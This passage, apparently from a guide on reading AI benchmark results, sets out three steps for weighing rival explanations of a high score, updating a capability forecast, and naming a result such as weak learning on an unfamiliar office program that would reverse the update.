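3. **Weigh the rival explanations.** Give each one a probability of producing the score. Practice on similar tasks, heavy search, the choice of the best run and a leak of the tasks all belong on the list, and the largest of these probabilities usually matters most.

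4. **Update.** Multiply, divide by the total, and carry the answer through to the question from the first step, where it will normally shrink. Treat several scores from one model on related tests as little more than one score.

5. **Name the next result that would reverse the update.** After Astra, one such result would be a model that masters ARC-AGI-3 but, with its own memory features on, barely improves after practice on a simulated robot or an unfamiliar office program that most people pick up in an afternoon. Someone who can't think of any result that would lower the forecast again should go back to the third step.
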